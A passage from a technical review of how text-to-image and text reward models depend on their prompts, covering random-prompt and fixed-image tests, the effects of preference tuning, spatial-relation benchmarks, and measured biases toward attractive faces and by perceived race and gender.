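A second measure is closer to the test for preference pairs. It compares answers to the same question and measures how many standard deviations the model's score rises for each one-point rise in the human rating. If this slope is zero, the model no longer scores better-rated answers higher. The figures below are for HelpSteer, an older dataset in which 378 questions have four rated answers each.

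| Model | Fall in score, random prompt | Slope, true prompt | Slope, generic prompt | Slope, random prompt | Slope, nearest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| URM | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Tulu-3 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ArmoRM | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
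| DPA | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Without the right prompt, the first three models no longer prefer better answers. The other three keep about 30% to 50% of their preference, so their rankings depend partly on qualities they reward regardless of the prompt.

The size of the fall in score doesn't predict which group a model belongs to. Under a wrong prompt, ArmoRM's and DPA's scores fall more than those of any other model, yet both still score the better-rated answers higher. If a wrong prompt lowers the scores of all four answers by the same amount, their order stays the same. So a large fall in an image's score under a wrong prompt is poor evidence that the prompt affects which of two images a reward model scores higher.

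The negative slopes also need an explanation, because a model that merely stopped using the prompt would have a slope of zero or above, provided that the general qualities it rewards go with higher ratings. One plausible cause is that good answers are specific, so an answer that deals closely with one question looks especially wrong when paired with another. Rescoring with a wrong prompt may therefore add a new error as well as remove information. The same could happen with images if those that follow their own prompts more closely clash more with random prompts.

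### Empty prompts and averages over many prompts

Empty and generic prompts avoid that clash, but they are unlike anything in the training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list this among the limitations of their generic prompt. They also show that reward models can be sensitive to small changes in format. Deleting only the end-of-text marker shrank the penalty for a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one. A VLM reward model that behaves oddly when the prompt is missing may therefore be reacting to the unfamiliar input. For example, an empty prompt would turn VQAScore's question into "Does this figure show ?"

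An empty prompt does not isolate the image-only term either. If ∅ stands for the empty prompt, the margin is

r(x₁, ∅) − r(x₂, ∅) = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [i(x₁, ∅) − i(x₂, ∅)]

A CLIP-style model encodes the empty string as a text vector, as it does any other string, and some images will lie closer to that vector than others. The vector need not equal the average of the vectors for real prompts.

Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), avoids the problem by using only real prompts. It scores every image in the test set with every prompt and then removes the interaction term. On preference pairs, the remaining model ranks the images by the image-only term a(x), so its pair accuracy is the accuracy of that term. Subtracting this from the full model's accuracy gives the interaction's contribution to predicting the labels.

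The compute EMAP requires depends on the reward model's architecture. For 1,000 pairs with different prompts, EMAP scores 2,000 images against 1,000 prompts, which makes 2 million scores. A CLIP-style model computes each image and text vector only once, and a(x) then needs only the average text vector. A VLM has to process every combination separately, but averaging over a random sample of 50 prompts would reduce the work to 100,000 scores and should give a reasonable approximation.

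Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) use a measure that takes less computation in *Perceptual Score*. They shuffle one input among the test examples, for example by pairing each question with a different picture, and measure how much accuracy falls. They found that newer and more accurate models for answering questions about images tended to rely on the image less than older ones did. Shuffling the prompts of preference pairs in this way is the same as repeating the random-replacement test several times.

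Shuffling and EMAP can give different results, as the three invented models from the cup example show. In the two test pairs, people prefer the red cup for "a red cup" and the blue cup for "a blue cup". Shuffling here means swapping the two prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, true prompts | Accuracy, swapped prompts | Accuracy, EMAP | Average change in margin after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no interaction | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
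| 2, interaction too weak to change the winner | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3, correct for both prompts | 100% | 0% | tie | 2 |

For model 3, the swap replaces each prompt with its opposite, so accuracy falls below chance. EMAP averages over the two prompts, which leaves the cups tied. Real shuffles seldom produce exact opposites, but the example shows that a drop after shuffling can include errors caused by the wrong prompt as well as the loss of the right one. The change in margin distinguishes model 2 from model 1, but neither accuracy figure does.

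### When the size of the drop misleads

A small drop in accuracy does not always mean that a model disregards the prompt. If both images show the fox, the logo style and the white background equally well, even a perfect judge would have to choose between them on looks, and removing the prompt would change nothing. Suppose only one pair in ten contains images that differ in how well they fit the prompt. A model that judges those pairs perfectly with the prompt and at chance without it would lose only 5 points of accuracy overall. ImageReward's annotators rated how well each image matches its prompt, and those ratings could be used to find the pairs that differ. The drop in accuracy on those pairs would be much more informative than the drop over the whole test set.

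A large drop may only show that the model recognizes the subject. Suppose the prompt asks for a cat, and one generator draws a cat while a weaker one draws an unrecognizable shape. A model that can tell cats from other things will favor the first image, and it may lose that preference when a random prompt asks for a car. The model is using the prompt, but the drop doesn't show whether it would notice that requested horns were missing or that the number of cats was wrong. The language results also suggest this, since most of the models' penalties were far smaller for a sub-question than for a random prompt.

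Similar-but-wrong prompts are better for testing details such as background color, but only if the two images differ in the detail that the new prompt changes. If both images show a fox on a white background and the new prompt asks for a black background, both scores should fall by about the same amount and the ranking should not change. A model that ignores backgrounds would give the same ranking as a correct model.

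## Changing the prompt while the image stays fixed

A fixed-image test needs only one picture. If the picture shows a fox on a white background, a reward model should score it higher with "a fox on a white background" than with "a fox on a black background". There is no need to find a second picture that differs only in its background. The image-only term cancels, so the picture's attractiveness doesn't affect the comparison, but the prompt-only term remains, so the wrong prompts need more careful wording than in a test on preference pairs.

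### Edits that should lower the score

The test changes one thing in a prompt that correctly describes the image. The main kinds of change follow, each with a flaw that can spoil the test.

| Edit | Correct prompt → edited prompt | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "a dog on a sofa" → "a dog and a cat on a sofa" | an added object makes the prompt longer |
| Attribute | "a green apple" → "a blue apple" | the edited prompt describes something implausible |
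| Attribute swap | "a white cat on a black chair" → "a black cat on a white chair" | one combination may be more usual |
| Count | "three stop signs" → "four stop signs" | smaller numbers may be more common in correct prompts |
| Spatial relation | "a lamp above a desk" → "a lamp under a desk" | one arrangement is much more usual |
| Negation | "a street with cars" → "a street with no cars" | "no" appears only in wrong prompts |
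| Style | "a watercolor of a lighthouse" → "a photograph of a lighthouse" | a style word may raise the score of any image |
| Requested text | "a sign that reads OPEN" → "a sign that reads SHUT" | the lettering in the image may be illegible |

A person has to check that each edited prompt is wrong for the image. *SugarCrepe*, which uses captioned photographs from COCO, gives the example of "a man and a child sitting on a sofa", where replacing "child" with "girl" may leave the caption true. The benchmark's developers checked the edited captions against the images by hand and removed any that still fit. In their tests, people chose the right caption in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of edit.

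A text-only model, which receives both prompts but no image, should score about 50%. On earlier benchmarks, text-only models outscored the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. *SugarCrepe* used ChatGPT to write more fluent wrong captions, then filtered the examples with two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. The filtering balanced the set so that for every example in which the correct caption scored higher than the wrong one by certain amounts on the two measures, there was another in which it scored lower by about the same amounts. After that, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%.

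This filter balances only plausibility and grammar, so length can still reveal the correct caption when the edit adds something. A caption that mentions a fire hydrant and a trash can is usually longer than one that mentions only the hydrant, so a rule that always picked the shorter caption would get most of these examples right without an image. Adding a true detail to the correct caption to make both equally long removes this cue.

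*SugarCrepe* leaves out negation because a model could identify the wrong caption by the word "no" or "not". In one of its experiments, a CLIP model tuned with negated captions as wrong answers scored 99.5% on a test of the same kind, while one tuned without them scored 61.2%. On *SugarCrepe*'s own replacements and additions, the two models scored within half a point of each other, so the first model had probably learned that captions with "no" or "not" are wrong. A test can still use negation if it also appears in correct prompts. For example, "a street with no cars" should win for a picture of an empty street and lose for a picture of a busy one.

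For any kind of edit, if each prompt is correct for one of two images, as in Winoground, a text-only model scores exactly 50%. On *SugarCrepe*, it can score above or below 50% because the wrong captions have no matching images.

### Edits that should change little

Other edits change the words but keep the meaning. Suppose a picture shows one red cup to the left of one blue bowl. Here are six prompts for it.

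| Prompt | Change | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "a red cup to the left of a blue bowl" | none | reference |
| "a blue bowl to the right of a red cup" | reworded, same meaning | about the same |
| "a red cup to the right of a blue bowl" | relation | lower |
| "a blue cup to the left of a red bowl" | colors swapped | lower |
| "two red cups to the left of a blue bowl" | count | lower |
| "a red cup to the left of a blue plate" | object | lower |

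"A blue bowl to the right of a red cup" and "a red cup to the right of a blue bowl" contain the same words, but only the first describes the picture. A model whose score doesn't depend on word order must score them equally. It must also give the same score to the original prompt with the colors swapped.

The table gives only directions because there is no correct size for these changes. The scale of a reward is arbitrary, and nobody has established how much a wrong count should lower the score compared with a missing bowl. Score changes from rewording the correct prompt provide a baseline for comparison. As an invented example, suppose that rewording typically moves the score by 0.2 in either direction and a wrong color lowers it by 0.25. The model passes on color, but it might have failed with slightly different wording.

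*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes reworded prompts in a benchmark for reward models that score written answers. Each of its 1,097 items has four differently styled answers to one task, a prompt tailored to each answer, and two paraphrases of each prompt. A model counts as consistent only if it ranks the four answers in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. To check the material, Zhou and Li measured how similar in meaning the paraphrases were, had two language models review the items, used a third to settle disagreements, and inspected a random 20% by hand.

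One test with a fixed image uses three wordings of the correct prompt and three of a wrong one, and counts a success only if every correct wording scores higher than every wrong one. This requires six scores and gives nine comparisons. Consistent scores across wordings don't show that a model uses the prompt, since a model that ignores it would give every wording the same score.

### Why a score must depend on both inputs

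Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, argue that a measure of how well an image matches a text must be sensitive to both the text and the image, and must not benefit from known shortcuts. They tested four automatic metrics against these conditions. None is a reward model trained on preferences, but developers use them, as they use reward models, to check whether a generated image follows its prompt.

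CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's text and image vectors. The other three metrics use questions about the image. In TIFA, a language model writes questions based on the prompt, a second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) works in much the same way, but a correct answer about a dog's color, for example, doesn't count if the model didn't find a dog. In VPEval, a language model writes a small program that calls several vision tools, such as an object detector and a text reader.

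Ross and colleagues applied the metrics to real photographs and to images from four generators, with prompts from COCO and Winoground. No metric met every condition. They judged all four sensitive to the text, but each had mixed results for sensitivity to the image. The three question-based metrics also failed the shortcut condition, which didn't apply to CLIPScore.

Some of the sensitivity to text is undesirable. On COCO prompts, the question-based metrics gave lower scores to longer prompts, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.94. The scores correlated even more strongly with the number of questions, at −0.92 or below, because each additional question is another chance for an error. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that longer prompts may also be harder to draw, so the lower scores could be partly justified.

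One of their two kinds of evidence that the metrics underuse the image is weak. They found almost no correlation between the scores and three "visual" properties, such as how easily a word brings a picture to mind. But they calculated those properties from the words of the prompt, so there is no particular reason to expect a correlation even if a metric used the image perfectly.

The other evidence comes from removing or scrambling an input. When Ross and colleagues replaced each image with a random one, scores on all four metrics fell sharply. Scrambling the word order lowered the scores less, and CLIPScore was the least affected. When a language model that received no image answered the questions, the scores were almost as high as before.

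The answers were easy to guess. On COCO, the expected answer to more than 99% of the yes-or-no questions was "yes", and the first option was correct in about 94% of the multiple-choice questions. A model that always answers "yes" would score well on such a test, however bad the image is.

The fall with random images shows that the metrics use the image when it is unrelated to the prompt, but not that they would detect a cup on the wrong side of a bowl. To test that, "no" must be the right answer to the questions much more often. A fixed-image test meets this requirement because every wrong prompt describes something the picture doesn't show.

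### What the reward models scored

Su and colleagues tested preference-trained reward models with the image held fixed. They converted five existing benchmarks into triples of an image x, a correct prompt c_w and an incorrect prompt c_l. A triple counted as correct when r(x, c_w) was higher than r(x, c_l), so random guessing would score 50%.

Winoground and SugarCrepe already consist of captions. The test uses three groups of SugarCrepe edits, which add something, replace something, or swap two things. CV-Bench consists of questions about pictures, so its questions on spatial relations and counting were turned into pairs of prompts, one with the correct answer and the other with an altered answer or a wrong multiple-choice option. For example, a question about how many chairs a room contains could become "a room with three chairs" and "a room with four chairs". WhatsUp tests position, both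 within the picture ("in the top-left") and relative to another object ("above"). CountBench tests counting up to ten.

The last row shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM without preference tuning. Su and colleagues asked it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Added | Replaced | Swapped | Winoground | Position, WhatsUp | Relations, CV-Bench | CountBench | Counting, CV-Bench | Average |
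|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.9 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 82.6 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 81.6 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 73.8 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 91.9 | 81.9 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 79.9 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| ImageReward | 96.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 63.4 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| HPSv3 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 87.2 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
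| UnifiedReward | 92.1 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 59.5 | 77.2 |
| VQAScore | 92.3 | 88.8 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 84.6 | 79.2 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 98.3 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 85.9 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

The first four models fail almost completely on spatial relations, scoring between 48.9% and 52.0% on WhatsUp, where chance is 50%. They do slightly better than chance on Winoground. Its 400 examples give 800 triples, for which the sampling error around 50% is about 3.5 points, and all four models beat 50% by more than that.

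Yet the same models usually detect a missing object. When the wrong caption mentions something that isn't in the image, ImageReward scores 96.1%, and even PickScore, the weakest of the four, scores 81.6%. The models clearly respond to the prompt, but much more reliably to the objects it mentions than to how those objects are supposed to be arranged.

Prompt length could account for some of the success with additions. A model that always gave the longer prompt a lower score would pass without comparing the prompt with the picture. Two findings suggest this isn't the main explanation. The models also score 78% or more on replacements, which change the length much less. And Ross and colleagues found that CLIPScore, unlike the question-based metrics, tended to rise with prompt length for most image sources, which would make additions harder for CLIP.

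Accuracy on replacements also varies with what the edit replaces. *SugarCrepe* reports that ViT-H-14, one of the larger CLIP models it tested, scored 96.5% when the edit replaced an object, 84.8% for an attribute and 71.8% for a relation. On swaps, the model scored 67.5% for objects and 73.1% for attributes. Su and colleagues don't break their results down this way, so HPSv2's 81.9% on replacements may combine very good results on objects with poor ones on relations.

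ImageReward scores 83.9% on swaps, which stands out among the older models. Its cross-attention may help it match a color to the right object, but it didn't help with position, where ImageReward scores 52.0%. Without results for the BLIP model that ImageReward started from, we can't tell how much of either score comes from preference training.

HPSv3 scores far higher than the older models on spatial relations, but lower than any other model in the table on both additions and replacements. A tendency to give longer prompts higher scores would explain its low score on additions, but would hardly explain its low score on replacements.

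CLIP's scores also differ between the two counting tests. It scores 82.6% on CountBench and 57.8% on the counting questions of CV-Bench, so neither score alone should be used as a measure of counting ability in general.

Su and colleagues also tried UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It averaged 69.6%, below the ordinary version's 77.2%. But its developers trained it only to compare two images side by side, and here it had to rate one image at a time, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer reasoning helps.

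### What preference tuning does to a VLM

HPSv3 scores lower than the untuned VLM by 16.5 points on Winoground, 23.6 points on swaps and 11.1 points on WhatsUp. CountBench is the only test on which it scores higher. But it predicts human choices better, with 66.8% pair accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs compared with the VLM's 56.6%. Su and colleagues conclude that tuning on preferences weakens the model's ability to interpret pictures.

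Ma and colleagues started from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so the comparison isn't a strict before and after. Su and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested two smaller VLMs, Qwen3-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, before and after tuning each one on ImageReward's preference pairs.

| Model | Pair accuracy, ImageReward | Fixed-image average | Winoground | Swapped | Relations, CV-Bench | Position, WhatsUp |
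|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B, before | 55.3% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 93.4% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-2B, after | 66.3% | 78.4% | 66.8% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 73.2% |
| SmolVLM2, before | 55.7% | 76.1% | 69.7% | 83.3% | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| SmolVLM2, after | 58.4% | 69.4% | 62.8% | 71.4% | 55.5% | 59.8% |

(For Qwen3-2B, the text of the paper gives the fall on CV-Bench relations as 19.0 points, but the accuracies in its table differ by only 8.4.)

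Both models lost about 7 points on average, and both lost the most on WhatsUp. SmolVLM2's pair accuracy rose by only 2.7 points. The loss is therefore not limited to HPSv3 or to one family of VLMs. PickScore and HPSv2 also average lower than plain CLIP, by 4.4 and 1.9 points, which fits the pattern if their developers started from the CLIP model in the table.

It is less clear what the models lost. Su and colleagues trained only the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language model and a new output layer that turns its internal features into a score. They left the image network unchanged, so the language model receives the same information about the picture before and after tuning. Any damage therefore happens in those nine layers or in the output layer.

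The new output layer probably accounts for some of it. Before tuning, the score is the probability of "Yes", which draws on what the VLM has learned about answering questions. The new layer starts with random values and learns from preference pairs which features to use. If position seldom decides which image people prefer, training does little to make the layer use features that encode position, even if they are still there.

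An experiment by Su and colleagues supports this. They tuned the probability of "Yes" directly on the same preference pairs, without a new layer. Fixed-image accuracy stayed near its original level early in training and then fell only mildly, although pair accuracy ended about 2 points lower than with the new layer. Among the models with the new layer, versions saved early in training did worse on the fixed-image tests than later ones. An output layer that was still learning would explain this, whereas gradual forgetting would make the later versions worse.

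### Do the results carry over to generated images?

The benchmarks consist largely of photographs with ordinary captions. In practice, a reward model scores generated images, which may contain half-formed objects, against user prompts, which may be little more than a list of style words. A model could therefore do badly on the benchmarks but better on the images and prompts it was made for.

These models' training data does include some photographs and captions, though. Some of HPD v2's prompts come from COCO captions. HPDv3 adds 57,759 photographs, and its developers used VLMs to describe them and produce more prompts.

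As a more direct check, Su and colleagues trained a second version of the Qwen3-2B reward model, adding their shared-image pairs to the preference pairs. Most of the added images were photographs or simple computer-rendered scenes. The second version averaged 85.3% on the fixed-image tests, against 78.4% for the version trained only on preference pairs. The improvement carried over to generated images. On MJ-Bench, which includes pairs of generated images with human labels for which one fits the prompt better, the second version scored 68.0% and the first 62.4%. The improvement was largest for counting and position.

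The fixed-image average is still a poor guide to which reward model will choose the best images. GenEval is a benchmark that checks whether generated images contain the requested objects, colors, counts and positions. Su and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 50 images per GenEval prompt. The rank correlation between the fixed-image average and GenEval accuracy works out at about 0.6 with the generator SD-Turbo and 0.5 with FLUX.1-Schnell. This covers the seven preference-trained or ready-made models in the first results table above, but not the untuned VLM. With only seven models, both figures are very uncertain. CLIP is the clearest exception, ranking fifth of the seven on the fixed-image tests but first on GenEval with FLUX.1-Schnell, although the top five are within about a point of each other.

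### Interference from the prompt-only term

If a reward model tends to score some prompts higher than others regardless of the image, this can raise or lower its fixed-image accuracy. For example, if the wrong prompts are usually longer, a model that scores long prompts lower will look better than it is, and one that scores them higher will look worse.

Making each prompt correct for one of the images prevents false success, but not false failure. In the two-cup example, model 3 picks the right cup for each prompt, but its offsets make it choose the wrong prompt for the blue cup. It gets one of the two images right, the same score as model 1, which has no interaction.

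HPSv2 may score 50.0% on WhatsUp because its score carries no information about position, or because that information is too weak to outweigh its general preference for some captions over others.

To help separate them, one could score each prompt against a few hundred unrelated images and subtract its average score before comparing prompts. That average is an estimate of b(c), though it depends on which images are used. Su and colleagues report accuracies without such a correction. It would require almost no extra compute for CLIP-style models.

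### Comparing prompts is not what these models learn

Neither preference training nor best-of-n selection requires a reward model to judge which of two prompts fits an image better. A fair objection to testing HPSv3 with a fixed image is that the test measures a skill the model was never trained in and its users may never need.

The objection applies when a model fails because of its offsets, since they never change which image scores highest, but not when the interaction between prompt and image is missing. If replacing "left" with "right" changes every image's score by the same amount, the model can't use that word to choose between a picture with the cup on the left and one with the cup on the right. A user who asked for the cup on the left would then get whichever picture scored higher for other reasons.

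The same distinction matters for the losses after tuning. Tuning may let the offsets drift, which could lower fixed-image accuracy by several points without making the model any worse at ranking images. But offsets weren't the only problem. Both images in an MJ-Bench pair have the same prompt, so any offset cancels, and adding captioned pairs still raised accuracy there by 5.6 points. The version trained only on preferences therefore had room to improve at matching images to prompts. Su and colleagues give no MJ-Bench score for Qwen3-2B before tuning, so we can't tell whether preference tuning made it worse at choosing between images. A starting score of 75% would mean that it did, but a score of 62% would not.

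## Changing the image, alone and together with the prompt

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare images that share a prompt. A fixed-prompt test does the same with two images that differ in a controlled way. The part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels in the comparison, but the part that depends only on the image remains. It can outweigh the match to the prompt, as it can during selection and training.

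How the score should change depends on whether the prompt specifies the detail that was changed. If the prompt describes a kettle on the right burner and the new image shows it on the left, the score should fall. But if the prompt is "a photo of a doctor" and the new image shows an older doctor, both images fit the prompt equally well, so a consistent difference in score suggests that the model has a preference that doesn't come from the prompt.

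### Images that break the prompt

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, built a benchmark of 365 image pairs for spatial relations. GPT-5 wrote prompts describing scenes with several objects, then changed one to three of the relations in each. For example, a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right swap places, while the pot lid, spoon and salt jar stay in place. A generator drew one image from each version of the prompt. The reward model scores both images with the original prompt and is correct if it scores the image drawn from that prompt higher.

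Both images in a pair come from the same generator, so differences in quality between generators can't determine the result. People also checked the pairs. In a larger training set that Tang and colleagues built in the same way, the checkers discarded a pair if the original image didn't match its own prompt or if the altered image had the same layout as the original.

The table gives pair accuracies. HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2, and SpatialScore is the reward model that Tang and colleagues trained on their own 80,000 pairs.

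| Model | One relation changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 43.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| VQAScore | 56.7% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| UnifiedReward | 58.3% | 62.7% | 60.5% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
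| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

With 365 pairs, the 95% sampling error around 50% is about 5 points, so the results for HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore are consistent with guessing. HPSv3 does better than chance but still picks the wrong image in about a third of the pairs. Its accuracy is far below the 85.9% it scored on WhatsUp's fixed-image test of position. The prompts probably explain much of that gap, because they describe several relations and the wrong image may violate only one, while WhatsUp's captions describe a single relation.

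SpatialScore and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only two or three pairs, too few to say which is better. SpatialScore also had the advantage of training on pairs made with the same generators and procedure. In all of those pairs, the image from GPT-5's original prompt wins. If the original prompts tend to describe more natural arrangements than the altered ones, SpatialScore could learn to recognize many of the winners without using the prompt. Rescoring the 365 pairs with an empty or random prompt would help show how much of the 95.8% doesn't depend on the prompt.

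Tang and colleagues tested the general VLMs differently from the reward models, showing each VLM both images at once and having it choose one. A VLM may favor the first or second position, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies. A VLM that always chose the first image would then score 50%.

The average doesn't show how often a VLM contradicts itself, though. A VLM with 60% accuracy might be right in both orders on 60% of the pairs and wrong in both on the rest. Or it might be right in both orders on only 20% and choose whichever image comes first on the other 80%.

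### Why the wrong image should be more attractive

If the two images in a pair have equal image-only terms, a model passes if its interaction favors the right image by any amount. If the wrong image has the higher image-only term, the interaction has to favor the right image by more than that difference. The pairs from Tang and colleagues probably include both cases, because nobody chose the wrong images for their looks.

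Accuracy on such pairs can be much higher than accuracy in best-of-n selection. As an invented example, suppose that image-only terms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that following the prompt adds 1 point. An image that follows the prompt then outscores a randomly chosen wrong image 76% of the time. But if only one of 50 images follows the prompt, it outscores all 49 others only about 13% of the time. Picking the highest of 50 scores tends to select images with an unusually high image-only term, so a test should include wrong images of that kind.

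To build one, researchers could generate many images for each prompt, have people mark those that don't follow it, and pair each of these with a less attractive image that does. Human ratings or an independent aesthetic predictor would measure attractiveness better than the reward model under test, because using that model would select images it overrates and make it look worse than its competitors. Grouping the pairs by the gap in attractiveness would show how large the gap has to be before the model prefers an image with the wrong count or position.

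The labels in such a test have to record which image follows the prompt, not which one people prefer. Preference labels collected under HPD v2's rules, which prioritize appearance, would often mark the wrong image as correct.

A single pair also can't show whether the score keeps falling as errors accumulate. *T2IScoreScore*, a 2024 benchmark by Saxon and colleagues, arranges the images for a prompt in a graph of increasing error. For the prompt "two red cups next to a blue bowl", one path might lead from a correct image to one with a red bowl, and then to one with a red bowl and a single cup. Another might lead from the correct image to one without a bowl. The score should fall at each step along a path. Images on different paths don't need a fixed order, because it isn't obvious whether a missing bowl is worse than a wrong color and a missing cup.

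The results from Tang and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Every model was more accurate when two or three relations had changed than when only one had.

### Attractive faces

A prompt such as "a photo of a face" gives no reason to score an attractive face higher than a plain one. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether reward models do so anyway. They used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time in 100 celebrity portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset. The 40 attributes are the dataset's own labels, such as "attractive", "young", "chubby" and "wearing lipstick". Four random edit strengths per attribute and portrait gave 16,000 images.

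Every image had the prompt "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between the scores and the strength of the edit. MPS is another reward model trained on human preferences.

| Model | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive, 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive, 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | attractive, 0.52 | 0.52 |
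| MPS | attractive, 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes, −0.39 | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | blond hair, 0.37 | at most 0.31 in size |
| CLIP | heavy makeup, −0.33 | at most 0.27 in size |

CLIP and the aesthetic predictor serve as controls. "Attractive" is not among the five strongest attributes for either. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are tuned versions of CLIP, so the comparison suggests that their higher scores for attractive faces come from the preference data rather than from CLIP itself. Mannering and colleagues describe both controls as not trained on human preferences, but this is less true of the aesthetic predictor, which learned from people's ratings of how good pictures look.

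These correlations don't measure the size of the effect in points. For HPSv2.1, edit strength accounts for about 46% of the variance in scores, but only among very similar portraits. So we can't tell whether making a face more attractive raises the score by more than a missing object lowers it.

The edits may also change more than the intended attribute. The editing network may produce cleaner images when it moves a face toward a type that was common in its training data. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, because it was the only one of the preference models whose training data included real photographs. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 (about 12% of the variance) on both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of photographs with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractive people's photographs may also have better lighting or styling, and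 Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments fully isolates attractiveness.

They repeated the edited-image test with other prompts, including an empty one and detailed captions that a language model wrote for each image. These captions tended to weaken the correlation, but it disappeared only for ImageReward. For the other four preference models, part of the preference for attractive faces therefore doesn't depend on the prompt, which is the pattern a difference in the image-only term would produce.

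One illustrative pair of images resembles the hard test described above, but the less attractive image has better technical quality rather than a better match to the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, generated an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, generated an unattractive face with the same structure and no obvious flaws. With the prompt "a photo of a face", ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the flawed but attractive face higher. ImageReward, for example, scored it 0.79 and the other face 0.51.

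### Perceived race and gender

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score*, applied the same idea to perceived race and gender. They used three datasets of matched images, in which the people differ mainly in these attributes while the pose or the workplace stays roughly the same. The prompts named an occupation or a trait, as in "a photo of a trustworthy person". For each reward model, dataset and prompt, they put all scores on a common scale and fitted a regression:

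score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

A nonzero β₂ means that the model scores men and women differently under that prompt. The last coefficient, β₃, shows whether the gender difference varies with race. The images were also ranked within each matched set, and the ranks were averaged for each racial group.

Prompts that named an occupation produced the largest gender differences, making up an average of 27.4 of the top 30 across PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, VQAScore and CLIP. The models tended to give higher scores to whichever gender US employment statistics show as the majority in an occupation. However, they scored men higher in a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while the reverse did not happen in majority-male ones. The differences were smaller in a dataset whose images show uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave the models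 other evidence of the occupation.

HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people first and Asian people last for both positive prompts and negative ones such as "dishonest". Because the order is the same for every trait, the image-only term could produce it. VQAScore ranked White people first for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. An image-only term can't change the order between prompts, so this result requires an interaction between image and prompt. The occupation results also require an interaction wherever the favored gender changes with the job.

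A reward model can depend heavily on the prompt and still be wrong. Prompt dependence is only useful if the ranking changes for a reason given in the prompt. In these tests, the words "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a dishonest person" changed which people scored higher, even though neither prompt specifies a gender or a race.

Average ranks don't show how large the differences are. A group that scored highest by a tiny amount in every matched set would have an average rank of 1. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that the images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. Some of these details may affect the scores, but they are less likely to explain a pattern that recurs across datasets with different kinds of images.

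### When such a preference is an error

A model that scores attractive faces higher may be predicting human choices correctly. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told the participants that all the images were AI-generated, but two faces in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to give the higher rank to whichever of the two real faces they found more attractive, even when asked about image fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018). The difference in attractiveness between the higher- and lower-ranked photographs was larger when participants were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

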